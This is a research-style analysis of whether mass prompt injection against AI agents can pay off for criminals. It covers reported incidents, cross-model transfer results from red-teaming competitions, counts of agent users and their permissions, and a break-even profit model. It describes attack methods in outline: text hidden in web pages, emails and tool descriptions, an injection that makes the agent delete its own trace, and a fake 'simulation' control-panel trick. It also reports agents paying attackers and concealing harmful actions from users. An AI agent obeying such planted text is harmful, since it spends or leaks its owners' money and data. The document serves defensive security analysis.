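- Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. Planted text could cause this, but so could an agent's own mistake.
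- Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, describes an attack involving AGENTS.md, a file in which programmers leave directions for coding agents. Malware on a programmer's computer could give a thief valuable access, but running it doesn't establish that anyone lost money.

The $88,000 false invoices of October 2026 are better evidence of criminal intent, but no one has confirmed that an agent helped get one paid.

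### What silence can mean

The lack of confirmed losses could mean that criminals are making few serious attempts, that victims don't notice successful attacks, or that those who do notice don't report them. If attempts are rare because agents are still poor targets, attacks could become worthwhile as agents grow more numerous and gain more authority. But if attacks are already succeeding unnoticed, mass injection may already be profitable.

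Proofpoint's observations favour the first explanation, at least for hidden text in email. The company monitors attacks on its customers and had found criminals developing tools but not using them widely. This is better evidence than a lack of reports from organisations that weren't looking. But it covers only what Proofpoint could see up to July, and the false invoices appeared three months later.

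A successful injection could be hard to detect. The agent uses its owner's account, so a payment may look like one the owner wanted. A programmer who sees a $3 charge for a software licence may assume that the agent needed it. If the agent sends a password to an attacker, the victim may discover the theft weeks later and blame malware or an old data breach. The calendar attack would make the cause even harder to find, because it makes the agent delete the injection.

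Small thefts can also easily go unreported. Suppose 10,000 agents each pay $3 for a useless key. The operator receives $30,000, but if only one owner in a thousand complains, there will be ten complaints, perhaps to ten different banks. Each bank would see a single $3 dispute and have little reason to examine the web page the agent had read.

A company that lost $88,000 would be much more likely to investigate. It might keep the result private to protect its reputation, but it would have reason to tell its bank, its insurer or the police. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against frequent large thefts than against many small ones.

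Payment companies' records could settle part of the question. Anyone can search a public cryptocurrency ledger for payments of a particular size, as Zscaler did. For card payments, the processor could count the purchases made through a fraudulent page and ask the cardholders whether an agent had made them. Such a count would be much better evidence about profit than another search for planted text.

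## Tests of whether one injection works on many agents

Many kinds of agent may read the same planted page, but the attacker earns money only from those that follow its instructions. If few of them do, the attacker needs more visits or more versions of the text. *Transfer* is the success of an injection on a model or product it was not written for. It depends on *platform homogeneity*, the degree to which systems are alike enough for one attack to work on many, with a monoculture as the extreme case.

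### Five ways for agents to be alike

Developers build an agent from several parts, most obviously the model, so two agents can share some parts and differ in others. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, using 120 planted attacks. Between 40% and 75% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

The product around the model may also matter. When Wei and colleagues ran the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two other agent programs, the attack success rate rose from 40% to 45.8% in one and 48.6% in the other. Planted emails succeeded in 18 of 40 cases in OpenClaw and 25 of 40 in another program, Nanobot. With so few cases, chance could explain these differences, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the most and least resistant models.

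Tools are a third layer. An agent reads a description of each tool before choosing one, then reads the tool's output. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested identical text in each place on 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the text 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, obeying 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was less safe in the other. A web page reaches an agent as tool output, so an attacker who writes a page and one who makes a tool could find different models easy to attack.

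Agents also receive pages in different formats, such as plain text or the page's underlying code, and users choose different settings. The flaw in Claude for Chrome that Constantin describes became more serious once the user had let the assistant act without asking, even though the model and product were the same.

An attack that must get through all these layers may succeed on few agents. Suppose an injection works on the models behind 40% of agents, 50% of agents receive the page in a format that lets it work, and 20% can pay without approval. If these three traits are independent, the attack succeeds on 4% of agents. If the same carelessly built products have all three, it could succeed on as many as 20%.

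### The same text in front of many systems

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their census of the web. They gave each one to 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and asked for a summary of the page. They checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection.

| Format of the page | Obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
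| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's whole response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed the injections most often, at 8%. Many of the injections were hidden from human visitors, which leaves signs in a page's code. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the conversion to plain text, which removes those signs and makes the injection look like ordinary content.

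Some of the rates are low because code and server responses were often too long for a model to process. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for code only to 1.4%, but the remaining trials underrepresent the small models, which obeyed most often and had the most trouble with long inputs. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because few of its trials failed. In six cases, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

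An average success rate doesn't show whether the same injection works on many models. About 51 of the 1,300 plain-text trials succeeded. That total could come from 51 injections that each worked on a single model, or from four that each worked on nearly every model, which a thief would much prefer.

Zscaler tested one injection, the page that asked for $3, on 26 models. Its researchers ran each model in an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. Mascellino names the four that paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four come from two developers, which might mean that related models share a weakness.

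The fake cryptocurrency site fooled two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the site when shown no other source, and GPT-5.4 accepted it when shown other sources but not the real site. None of the 26 models was fooled when the researchers supplied the real site. But the researchers had asked the agent which sites it could trust, so it was already looking for fakes. Someone who asks an agent to check a cryptocurrency balance gives it no such warning.

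Tests of finished products are rarer. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports that one of twelve consumer assistants obeyed a hidden instruction and three warned the user. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with a sixth problem hidden in the file. Both solved the hidden problem, although they recognised that something was odd about the document. The extra problem fit the task, so neither assistant had much reason to refuse. The demonstration is very small, but it suggests that an injection may transfer better if it resembles the work the user asked for.

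### Attacks moved from one model to another

The largest tests of transfer come from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, which pays people to attack AI agents in simulated settings. In the first, in spring 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers then tried 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all tasks for most models. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. But some contestants attacked by chatting with the agent, which an attacker who can only put text on a web page can't do.

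The next competition used only planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that when the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These figures include attacks rerun on the same model they had first worked on, which affects the Opus figure most. About 67 attacks worked on Opus, and at least 22 of those must have been among the 44 that contestants had found on it, so at most 1.7% of the attacks found on other models worked on Opus.

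Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks found on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks found on Qwen, the easiest target in the reruns, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models but never on Opus. CAISI, a US government centre that worked on the analysis, reports the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

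An attacker may therefore be able to reach more products by putting in more effort at the start. In the competition, about one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus, compared with one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A criminal who targeted Opus would need about 17 times as many attempts, but the resulting text might work on many other products. Skill could explain part of the pattern, though, because the people who beat Opus may have written better attacks. Contestants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

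A later test on newer models found much less transfer. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected attacks from a contest to steal from a simulated bank and replayed them on 14 models from eight developers. In 2,809 of the attacks, the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients. Replaying the whole conversation made at least one model pay someone else in 73 cases:

| Models that made a forbidden payment | Attacks |
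|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

When Uchibeke replayed only the final message, ten attacks worked, each on only one model. An attacker who plants a page usually gets one chance to persuade an agent, so this test is closer to that situation. But the contestants talked directly to the agent and wrote their attacks for one bank.

The idea behind an attack transferred better than its exact wording. One trick accounted for 111 of the 130 forbidden payments in the full replays. It worked on seven of the 14 models, although no single version of any attack worked on more than five. An attacker who knows a good trick may therefore need only a few rewrites to reach more models, which would take less work than inventing a new attack for each.

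The models also behaved much more alike when a payment appeared to be allowed. In one part of the test, the agent's instructions let it make documented payments to an approved recipient, and 809 of 1,293 messages got all 14 models to pay that recipient. An injection might therefore work on more models if it makes a purchase look routine, as Howard's hidden problem may have done by looking like part of the quiz. But Zscaler's page also presented its $3 charge as routine, and 22 of 26 models didn't pay.

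### Do models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers might share weaknesses because they learned from much the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved forecasting questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs as causes. All three could also affect how models respond to planted text.

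Forecasters also err together when an event surprises everyone, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models share a particular flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include.

The same problem arises with injections. Suppose two models each follow 50 of 1,000 injections. If their failures were unrelated, they would have two or three in common on average. Now suppose that only 100 of the injections are well written and that each model follows a random half of those. They would have about 25 in common, ten times as many, because the bad injections fail on both. A developer needs to know whether the overlap comes from a shared flaw or from the quality of the injections, but a thief can use the 25 injections either way.

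### From models to agents in use

The share of models an injection works on can differ widely from the share of agents it reaches. If one model runs 80% of all agents and 20 others run 1% each, an injection that works only on the 20 less-used models works on 95% of models but reaches 20% of agents. One that works only on the dominant model reaches 80%. Zscaler's four models out of 26 could represent a large share of agents or almost none.

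Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested were jokes or protests that nobody had refined to work on a particular model, so their low success rates may understate what a determined thief could do. The success rates in Gray Swan's contest may overstate the threat, because the contestants knew more than real attackers usually do and the organisers had asked developers to turn off their protective filters.

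Attackers can also adapt their injections automatically. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model that was trained to write injections against one target and then succeeded against others without further training. Its ability to write attacks carried over, and it could write new text for each target. Variety among models therefore offers less protection, because attackers pay for the training once and can then produce new versions cheaply. They still need a way to test the versions and to show each agent the right one.

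Agents that resist one set of attacks may not resist another. In the tests in *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), agents running GPT-5.6 and Claude models were nearly immune, while some others were not. But *FrontierBreach*, by the AI security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Those attacks were tailored to realistic business tasks, so they show that each provider's models can fail, but not that the same text would work on all of them.

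Most of these tests also leave out part of the product, such as its filters or requests for approval. Organisers have started to address this. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition has become a recurring event, and a separate three-week contest offers prizes for injections that work on agent products people use.

### Correcting every copy at once

Uniformity can also help the defender. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can change the model, the filter or the product for every user at once. Such a fix could end an attack in a day, even if the planted text stayed online for years. Microsoft, by contrast, had to wait for computer owners to install its fix for the flaw that the Slammer worm used.

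Suppose an injection costs $3,000 to develop and earns $100 a day at full strength. If owners protect their own machines at the rate Allodi and colleagues considered, with 90% fixed after six months, the attack earns about $7,900 in total, equivalent to 79 days at full strength, for a profit of $4,900. If a vendor instead blocks it everywhere after ten days, the attack earns $1,000, for a net loss of $2,000.

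The attacker can respond by rewriting the text. If each new version costs $200 and lasts another ten days, it earns him a profit of $800, and after three rewrites he has recovered his loss. Central correction therefore works best when the vendor fixes the underlying weakness or finds each version too quickly for rewriting to be profitable. The vendor also has to learn of the attack first, which could take a long time if victims don't notice a $3 charge.

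Developers seem able to make large improvements. When Gray Swan's organisers reran the 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair because contestants had developed some of the attacks, at most 369, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on it again, 36% of the rest would have worked too. The organisers also gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, which could help with later corrections.

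However, a new model protects only those who use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still available for Zscaler's test in July 2026, and it paid. Filters can be quicker to change because they don't require a new model. In Uchibeke's test, providers' filters blocked 582 attempts before they reached the model, including 538 sent to GPT-6 Astra.

Some agents run on models that no one can correct for every user at once. Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so it can't change the copies that other people run. Two of the four models that paid Zscaler's test page were Llamas. OpenClaw users install the program on their own machines but can connect it to a model that a company runs. The company can correct that model for everyone, but each user has to update the program. Running an AI locally doesn't in itself make it safer. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security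 challenge for AI* describes how text in a document manipulated a writing assistant that ran entirely on the user's computer.

Criminals might therefore prefer a smaller group of agents whose owners update slowly. With the figures above, an attack lasts about eight times as long on individually maintained agents as on centrally run ones, so criminals would need about eight times as many exploitable agents on a centrally run product to make the same amount.

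## Counts of agents and of what they are allowed to do

Published figures about AI agents measure different things. One company reports how many people opened an account, another reports how many used its product in the past week, and researchers who scan the internet report how many copies responded. None of these figures measures how many agents a thief could use.

### Chatbot users and agent users

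OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from its developer conference on September 29. Its agents Codex and ChatGPT Work together have more than 35 million, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference. Codex began as a tool for programmers, and ChatGPT Work carries out longer office tasks. Their users are about 2.9% of the total, so counting everyone who uses ChatGPT as an agent user would overstate the installed base by a factor of about 34.

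In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's usage records up to June 2026. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts who were active in a 28-day period had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those on business plans. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of the text that it and ChatGPT generated for personal accounts, at least 19 times as much per user as ChatGPT.

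Chatbots and agents overlap. In one week that June, Codex used at least one outside tool in 60.3% of its turns, and ChatGPT did so in 21.9%. ChatGPT can browse the web, so it can read a page planted by an attacker. Its total number of users therefore matters for a fraud like the fake DeBank site, which only needed an assistant to recommend it, but is the wrong count for a fraud in which the agent has to send mail or spend money.

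### Forty million users of what?

OpenAI's published figure for its agents rose eightfold in less than five months of 2026.

| Date | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Over 5 million | Codex |
| July 21 | Over 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August 22 | About 20 million | Codex alone or both, depending on the report |
| September 29 | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
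| October 17 | Over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The first two figures come from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). For August, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that the head of Codex claimed it had 20 million users, while internal data that CNBC obtained showed about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. The October figure comes from 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), in a machine-written summary of an article by the publication Every.

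Some of the increase may be relabelling. In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app. That month, 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that OpenAI had not explained what a person had to do to count as "active". Outsiders could not tell how many of the new users were existing ChatGPT users who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. OpenAI also marked several milestones by resetting everyone's usage allowance, which encouraged people to use the agents more. But Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users had already increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, before any of these changes.

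Meta counts accounts rather than weekly users. It launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. That total includes anyone who tried Muse once in September and never returned, but a later weekly count would not.

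Adding Meta's 10 million to OpenAI's 40 million gives 50 million, but the sum mixes two units, counts some people twice and leaves out every other company. It also counts people rather than agents, and one person can run several. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Friar (2026) writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's researchers use 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

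Friar also reports that OpenAI's products reach 2.5 million businesses. This figure is even less useful as a count of agents, because a company counts once whether two employees are trying out ChatGPT or agents handle all its invoices.

### What the usage studies sampled

In December 2025 Yang and colleagues published an early study of how customers of Perplexity, an AI search company, used a browser agent. Johnston and colleagues summarise its main finding as the wide range of uses, which included productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that use of Perplexity's browser, Comet, was concentrated in knowledge-intensive occupations. Across studies of Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude, adoption was also higher in richer countries. These patterns matter because a population of agents with well-paid owners is worth more to a thief than its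 size suggests.

In 2026 Yang and colleagues compared two Perplexity products on matched tasks. The more autonomous one, Computer, did substantially more of the work itself than the search product, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. A customer who switches from search to Computer may therefore become a better target, even though Perplexity's number of users stays the same.

Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person over about six months, but Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, so the study evidently sampled a small fraction of sessions. Claude Code therefore had at least 235,000 users, and may have had far more.

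These companies all studied their own customers. *How are AI agents used?* warns that the research concentrates on American platforms and provides little information on Chinese ones, so a worldwide total based on it would be too low.

### Scanning for agents that people host themselves

OpenClaw users install the agent on their own machines, so no company has a complete list of them. Researchers can instead scan the internet by contacting addresses and noting which ones respond as OpenClaw would. The results vary widely, and Zhang and colleagues' figure of more than 40,000 is the lowest. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives hundreds of thousands within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular in late 2025. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks in late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet.

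The counts of insecure copies differ even more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports more than 900 in January that anyone could connect to without a password. *ASTELD* reports more than 30,000 with "material security risks" in March, and more than 15,000 that an attacker could take over through known flaws. A missing password and a known flaw are different problems, so we can't conclude from these counts that the danger grew 17-fold in about two months.

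These scans are a poor measure of how many copies prompt injection can reach. OpenClaw's developers meant it to run privately on the owner's device, and *ASTELD* attributes much of the exposure to faulty configuration, cloud hosting and owners' deliberate choices. A copy run as intended won't answer a scanner, but it still fetches web pages and messages, which can contain planted instructions. A scan may also include abandoned copies that no longer read anything. The 500,000 could therefore be lower than the number of copies installed and higher than the number in regular use.

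### What agents can reach

An attacker also needs to know what the agents have access to. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, read content from strangers and send information out. An attacker can make such an agent steal its owner's data even if it has no payment card. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that OpenClaw has all three abilities. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a typical installation can also run commands and read and change files by default. For OpenClaw, the number of installations is therefore a fair guide to the number of agents with broad access, although some owners will have restricted theirs.

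Many of these agents also hold credentials. The unprotected copies found in January leaked access keys and login tokens, which OpenClaw stored in plain text files. A badly configured database at Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed the keys of more than 32,000 registered agents. These leaks show that agents hold valuable secrets, but they came to light through mistakes, so they don't show what fraction of all agents hold such secrets.

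Evidence about spending is thinner. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand for shopping through Muse was so high that he had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). People are buying things with Muse's help, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on those sales, which gives it a reason to make buying easy. But we can't tell from a raised credit limit how many of the 10 million have bought anything, or whether Muse asked before paying.

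Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build on the company's models. Claude judged each call and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

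The 0.8% share of calls that are irreversible is a poor estimate of how many agents are allowed to take irreversible actions. An agent that edits files all day and sends one email has the same power to send mail as an agent that only sends email, but it adds far fewer irreversible calls to the total. Long programming jobs also generate many calls, so the sample overrepresents them. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests, which would push the estimate up rather than down, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades it saw were real.

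*How are AI agents used?* studies 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A list of tools shows what developers have made it possible for agents to do, but not how many people use each tool. According to the study, there is little evidence on how many agents have tools for taking actions.

### How often people let agents act alone

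The most detailed figures on permission are for Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action unless the user had changed the settings. In the February study of tool calls, Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. A wave of new customers can therefore temporarily lower the average authority of a product's agents, even as their number grows. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February.

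By mid-2026 people had loosened the controls further, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips requests for permission, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about typed commands. Almost half had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. This means about 48% of users let the agent run almost any command if those are percentages of all users, or about 24% if they are percentages of users with a rule.

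Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most were probably harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, an agent that asks permission evidently has more authority in practice than its settings suggest.

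On August 14 Anthropic began to replace these requests with *auto mode*, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks the ones it considers risky. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscription plans, and Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps in late October. The change gave many agents more authority at once, but they may also be harder to exploit, since auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but he notes that the other 11% got through, and he worries more about planted instructions than about an agent's own accidents.

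Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed 5.83% of the instructions in Codex's equivalent mode and 19.03% when Codex had full access, so the permission setting alone made a threefold difference. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, too few to rule out a success rate against Claude that would still be profitable for attackers when millions of agents read a page. The test also left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions.

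*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet continues on its own once a user has started it. If both had the same number of users, attackers would have more authority to exploit through Comet. Anthropic's percentages come from one company's customers, mostly programmers, so there is no good reason to apply them to Muse or Comet.

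### Many products, fewer models

Counting agent products overstates their variety. *FP-Agent* (2026) studied five browsing agents from leading AI companies, but two of them, Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, are OpenAI's. OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that are always running, at its September conference. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reports that Dots, Codex and ChatGPT Work all run on one framework, the software around the model. OpenAI has published the code, so other developers can build on it, which could lead to more products that all handle a page planted by an attacker the same way.

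According to the same report, people can use their ChatGPT allowance inside products from 16 partner companies, and those products presumably run on OpenAI's models when they do. Suppose ten agents each have 10% of the market, and seven of them use the same company's model. An injection that works on that model could reach 70% of users. A single product may also offer several models. OpenAI sells both GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, so two people using the same agent may not be vulnerable to the same attacks.

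Products can also share a source of add-ons. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, offers more than 56,000 *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that an agent loads when it needs them. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes several related projects that also use ClawHub. One of them, ZeroClaw, is a complete rewrite with stricter rules about which commands may contact the network. Scanners would count ZeroClaw and OpenClaw as different products, but a malicious skill could reach users of both.

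The available figures don't give market shares for coding agents. TickerTrends, a tracking firm cited by 虎嗅网, estimated that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10 and Claude Code by 5.2%, but growth rates don't show which is bigger. Anthropic has more revenue, at a yearly rate of about $65 billion in late July compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. However, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling access to its models, including to companies that build their own agents, which add to Claude's share of models but not to Claude Code's share of agent products. Counting the 30 entries in the *AI Agent Index* doesn't give market shares either, because an agent with a thousand users would count the same as one with ten million.

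### Figures that bear on an attacker's profit

The table judges each figure as an estimate of how many agents an attacker could use, or of how much they can do.

| Figure | Date | Source | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weekly users of OpenAI's products | September 2026 | OpenAI | Far too high, because most are not using agents |
| Over 40 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work | October 2026 | 新浪科技 | Too high if it includes casual use; too low for agents running, since some people run several |
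| Over 10 million Muse accounts | October 2026 | CNA | Too high, because it includes unused accounts |
| About 500,000 OpenClaw copies facing the internet | March 2026 | *ASTELD* | Unclear, because it misses private copies and may include abandoned ones |
| 25% of Claude Code sessions start without permission requests | Mid-2026 | Anthropic | Now too low for agents that don't ask a person; too high for agents with no check at all if auto mode has replaced some of these sessions |
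| 27% of tool calls have no apparent human involvement | Early 2026 | Anthropic | Too high if people review the work later; probably too low for late 2026 |
| 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible | Early 2026 | Anthropic | Too low, because it counts what agents did and not what they could do |
| Agents that can pay without approval | – | Missing from all the counts above | Unknown |
| Users of agents, by underlying model | – | Missing from all the counts above | Unknown |
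| Unfamiliar web pages and emails read per agent | – | Missing from all the counts above | Unknown |

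## Estimating when mass injection pays

Without those counts, nobody can say exactly when mass injection will become profitable. But a thief's profit depends on only a few quantities, so trying different values for each gives a rough idea of how many agents he needs and which missing counts matter most.

### The monthly profit

Call it an *encounter* when an agent reads planted text. Let E be the number of encounters in a month, and a the fraction of those agents with the authority the attack requires, such as being able to pay. Let s be the average success rate among the agents with that authority. V is what the thief keeps from each success after cashing out and losing some payments to reversals, and F is his fixed cost per month. His monthly profit is

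E × a × s × V − F

and he breaks even when

E = F/(a × s × V)

An extra encounter costs him nothing here, so he doesn't have to reach Herley's break-even density, only a large enough number of agents.

Suppose the thief has fixed costs of $1,000 a month and keeps $3 from each payment. He needs 333 payments a month to break even. If 1% of the agents that read his page can pay without approval, and the text works on 15% of those, he needs to reach about 2,200 agents that can pay, which takes about 220,000 encounters. These values are illustrative, although the $3 and the 15% match the price on Zscaler's fake documentation page and the share of models that paid it.

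If he keeps $300 from each success, he needs only about 2,200 encounters, but his income becomes erratic. He averages three or four payments a month, and if they arrive independently, he gets three or fewer and loses money in about 57% of months. If he keeps $3 but the text works on only 0.5% of the agents that can pay, he needs about 6.7 million encounters.

### From encounters to an installed base

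If each agent has a chance p of meeting the text in a month, the thief needs E/p agents in use to get E encounters that month. If p is one in a thousand, 220,000 encounters require 220 million agents. OpenAI's agents have about 40 million weekly users. If each user has one agent, about one in 180 agents would have to read his page every month to produce 220,000 encounters. The $300 version would need only one in 18,000, while the $3 version with a 0.5% success rate would need one in six.

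Agents are very unlikely to find an attacker's page by chance. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, an agent that opened 500 random pages in a month would have about a 0.4% chance of encountering any injection, and it would probably be a joke or a protest. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, and were concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and 1,000,000th.

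The thief therefore has to attract agents to his page. The page Zscaler found was full of search terms for a fake software package called requests-secure-v2. Such a page should easily rank first in searches for a name that nobody else uses, but few people or agents would have a reason to search for that name.

Email is different because the attacker decides how many copies to send. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it and falls for the attack. If agents read one inbox in 50, 11 million emails would produce 220,000 encounters. The spam campaign in Herley's comparison sent 350 million emails. If they had all arrived, the same fraction would give 7 million encounters, enough to break even at a success rate of 0.5%. If the share of inboxes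 that agents read doubled, the attacker would need half as many emails for the same number of encounters.

### One vendor or many

The average success rate, s, depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose a text works 4% of the time on one vendor's agents and 0.5% of the time on all others. If that vendor has the whole market, s is 4%, and the thief with $1,000 in costs needs about 830,000 encounters at $3. If it has a quarter of the market, s falls to about 1.4% and he needs 2.4 million. If its share then grows to half, he needs 1.5 million, even though the number of agents hasn't changed.

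The relevant share is the vendor's share of agents with the necessary authority. If the vendor has a quarter of all agents but three-quarters of those that can pay without approval, s is about 3.1%, and the thief needs only 1.1 million encounters. A vendor that makes spending easy could therefore be a much better target than its market share suggests.

Variety protects agents only if writing another injection is expensive. Suppose four vendors each have a quarter of the market, and the thief writes a separate text for each vendor's agents that works 4% of the time. If every text after the first costs another $1,000, he needs 3.3 million encounters to break even, more than he would need with one text for everyone. If each extra text costs $20, he needs about 880,000, almost as few as in a monoculture.

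The lower cost is plausible for an attacker with some technical skill. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that finds injections automatically. Training it cost about $20 in model fees, plus usage covered by a subscription that would otherwise have cost roughly $115. At $135 per extra text, the thief would need about 1.2 million encounters.

Sometimes a thief may not need separate texts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* identified 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. They told the agent it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. But the organisers could read every successful attack and pick out this pattern afterwards, whereas a thief has to discover it himself.

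### What the published figures imply

The fixed cost is the easiest term to estimate. Proofpoint found injection tools for rent from about $150 a month. The competition with 41 scenarios offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prize money per success. That probably understates a thief's costs, because many contestants presumably took part for interest or reputation, and a thief also has to pay for hosting, search manipulation and his own time. A reasonable range is $150 to $3,000 a month. Criminals paid the upper figure in 2024 to rent Atomic, the Mac credential stealer.

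The fraction of agents with authority is harder to estimate. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started without permission requests in mid-2026, so 25% is a plausible upper value for an attack that runs a command. The fraction that can spend money unsupervised is probably far lower, and a lower value of 0.1% is a guess.

Attack success rates vary by a factor of about 200. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of 40 tasks for testing agents, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 15.4% of the time when scored by automatic checks and 19.6% when judged by a language model. Anthropic reports a 0.1% success rate for single attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, using 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on many models.

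The rate also depends on what counts as success. Most attacks in the competition counted only if they also hid the harmful action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met every condition in only 8.5%. The higher figure may be right for a thief who takes cryptocurrency, because the victim can't reverse the payment, but a thief who takes cards needs the user not to notice.

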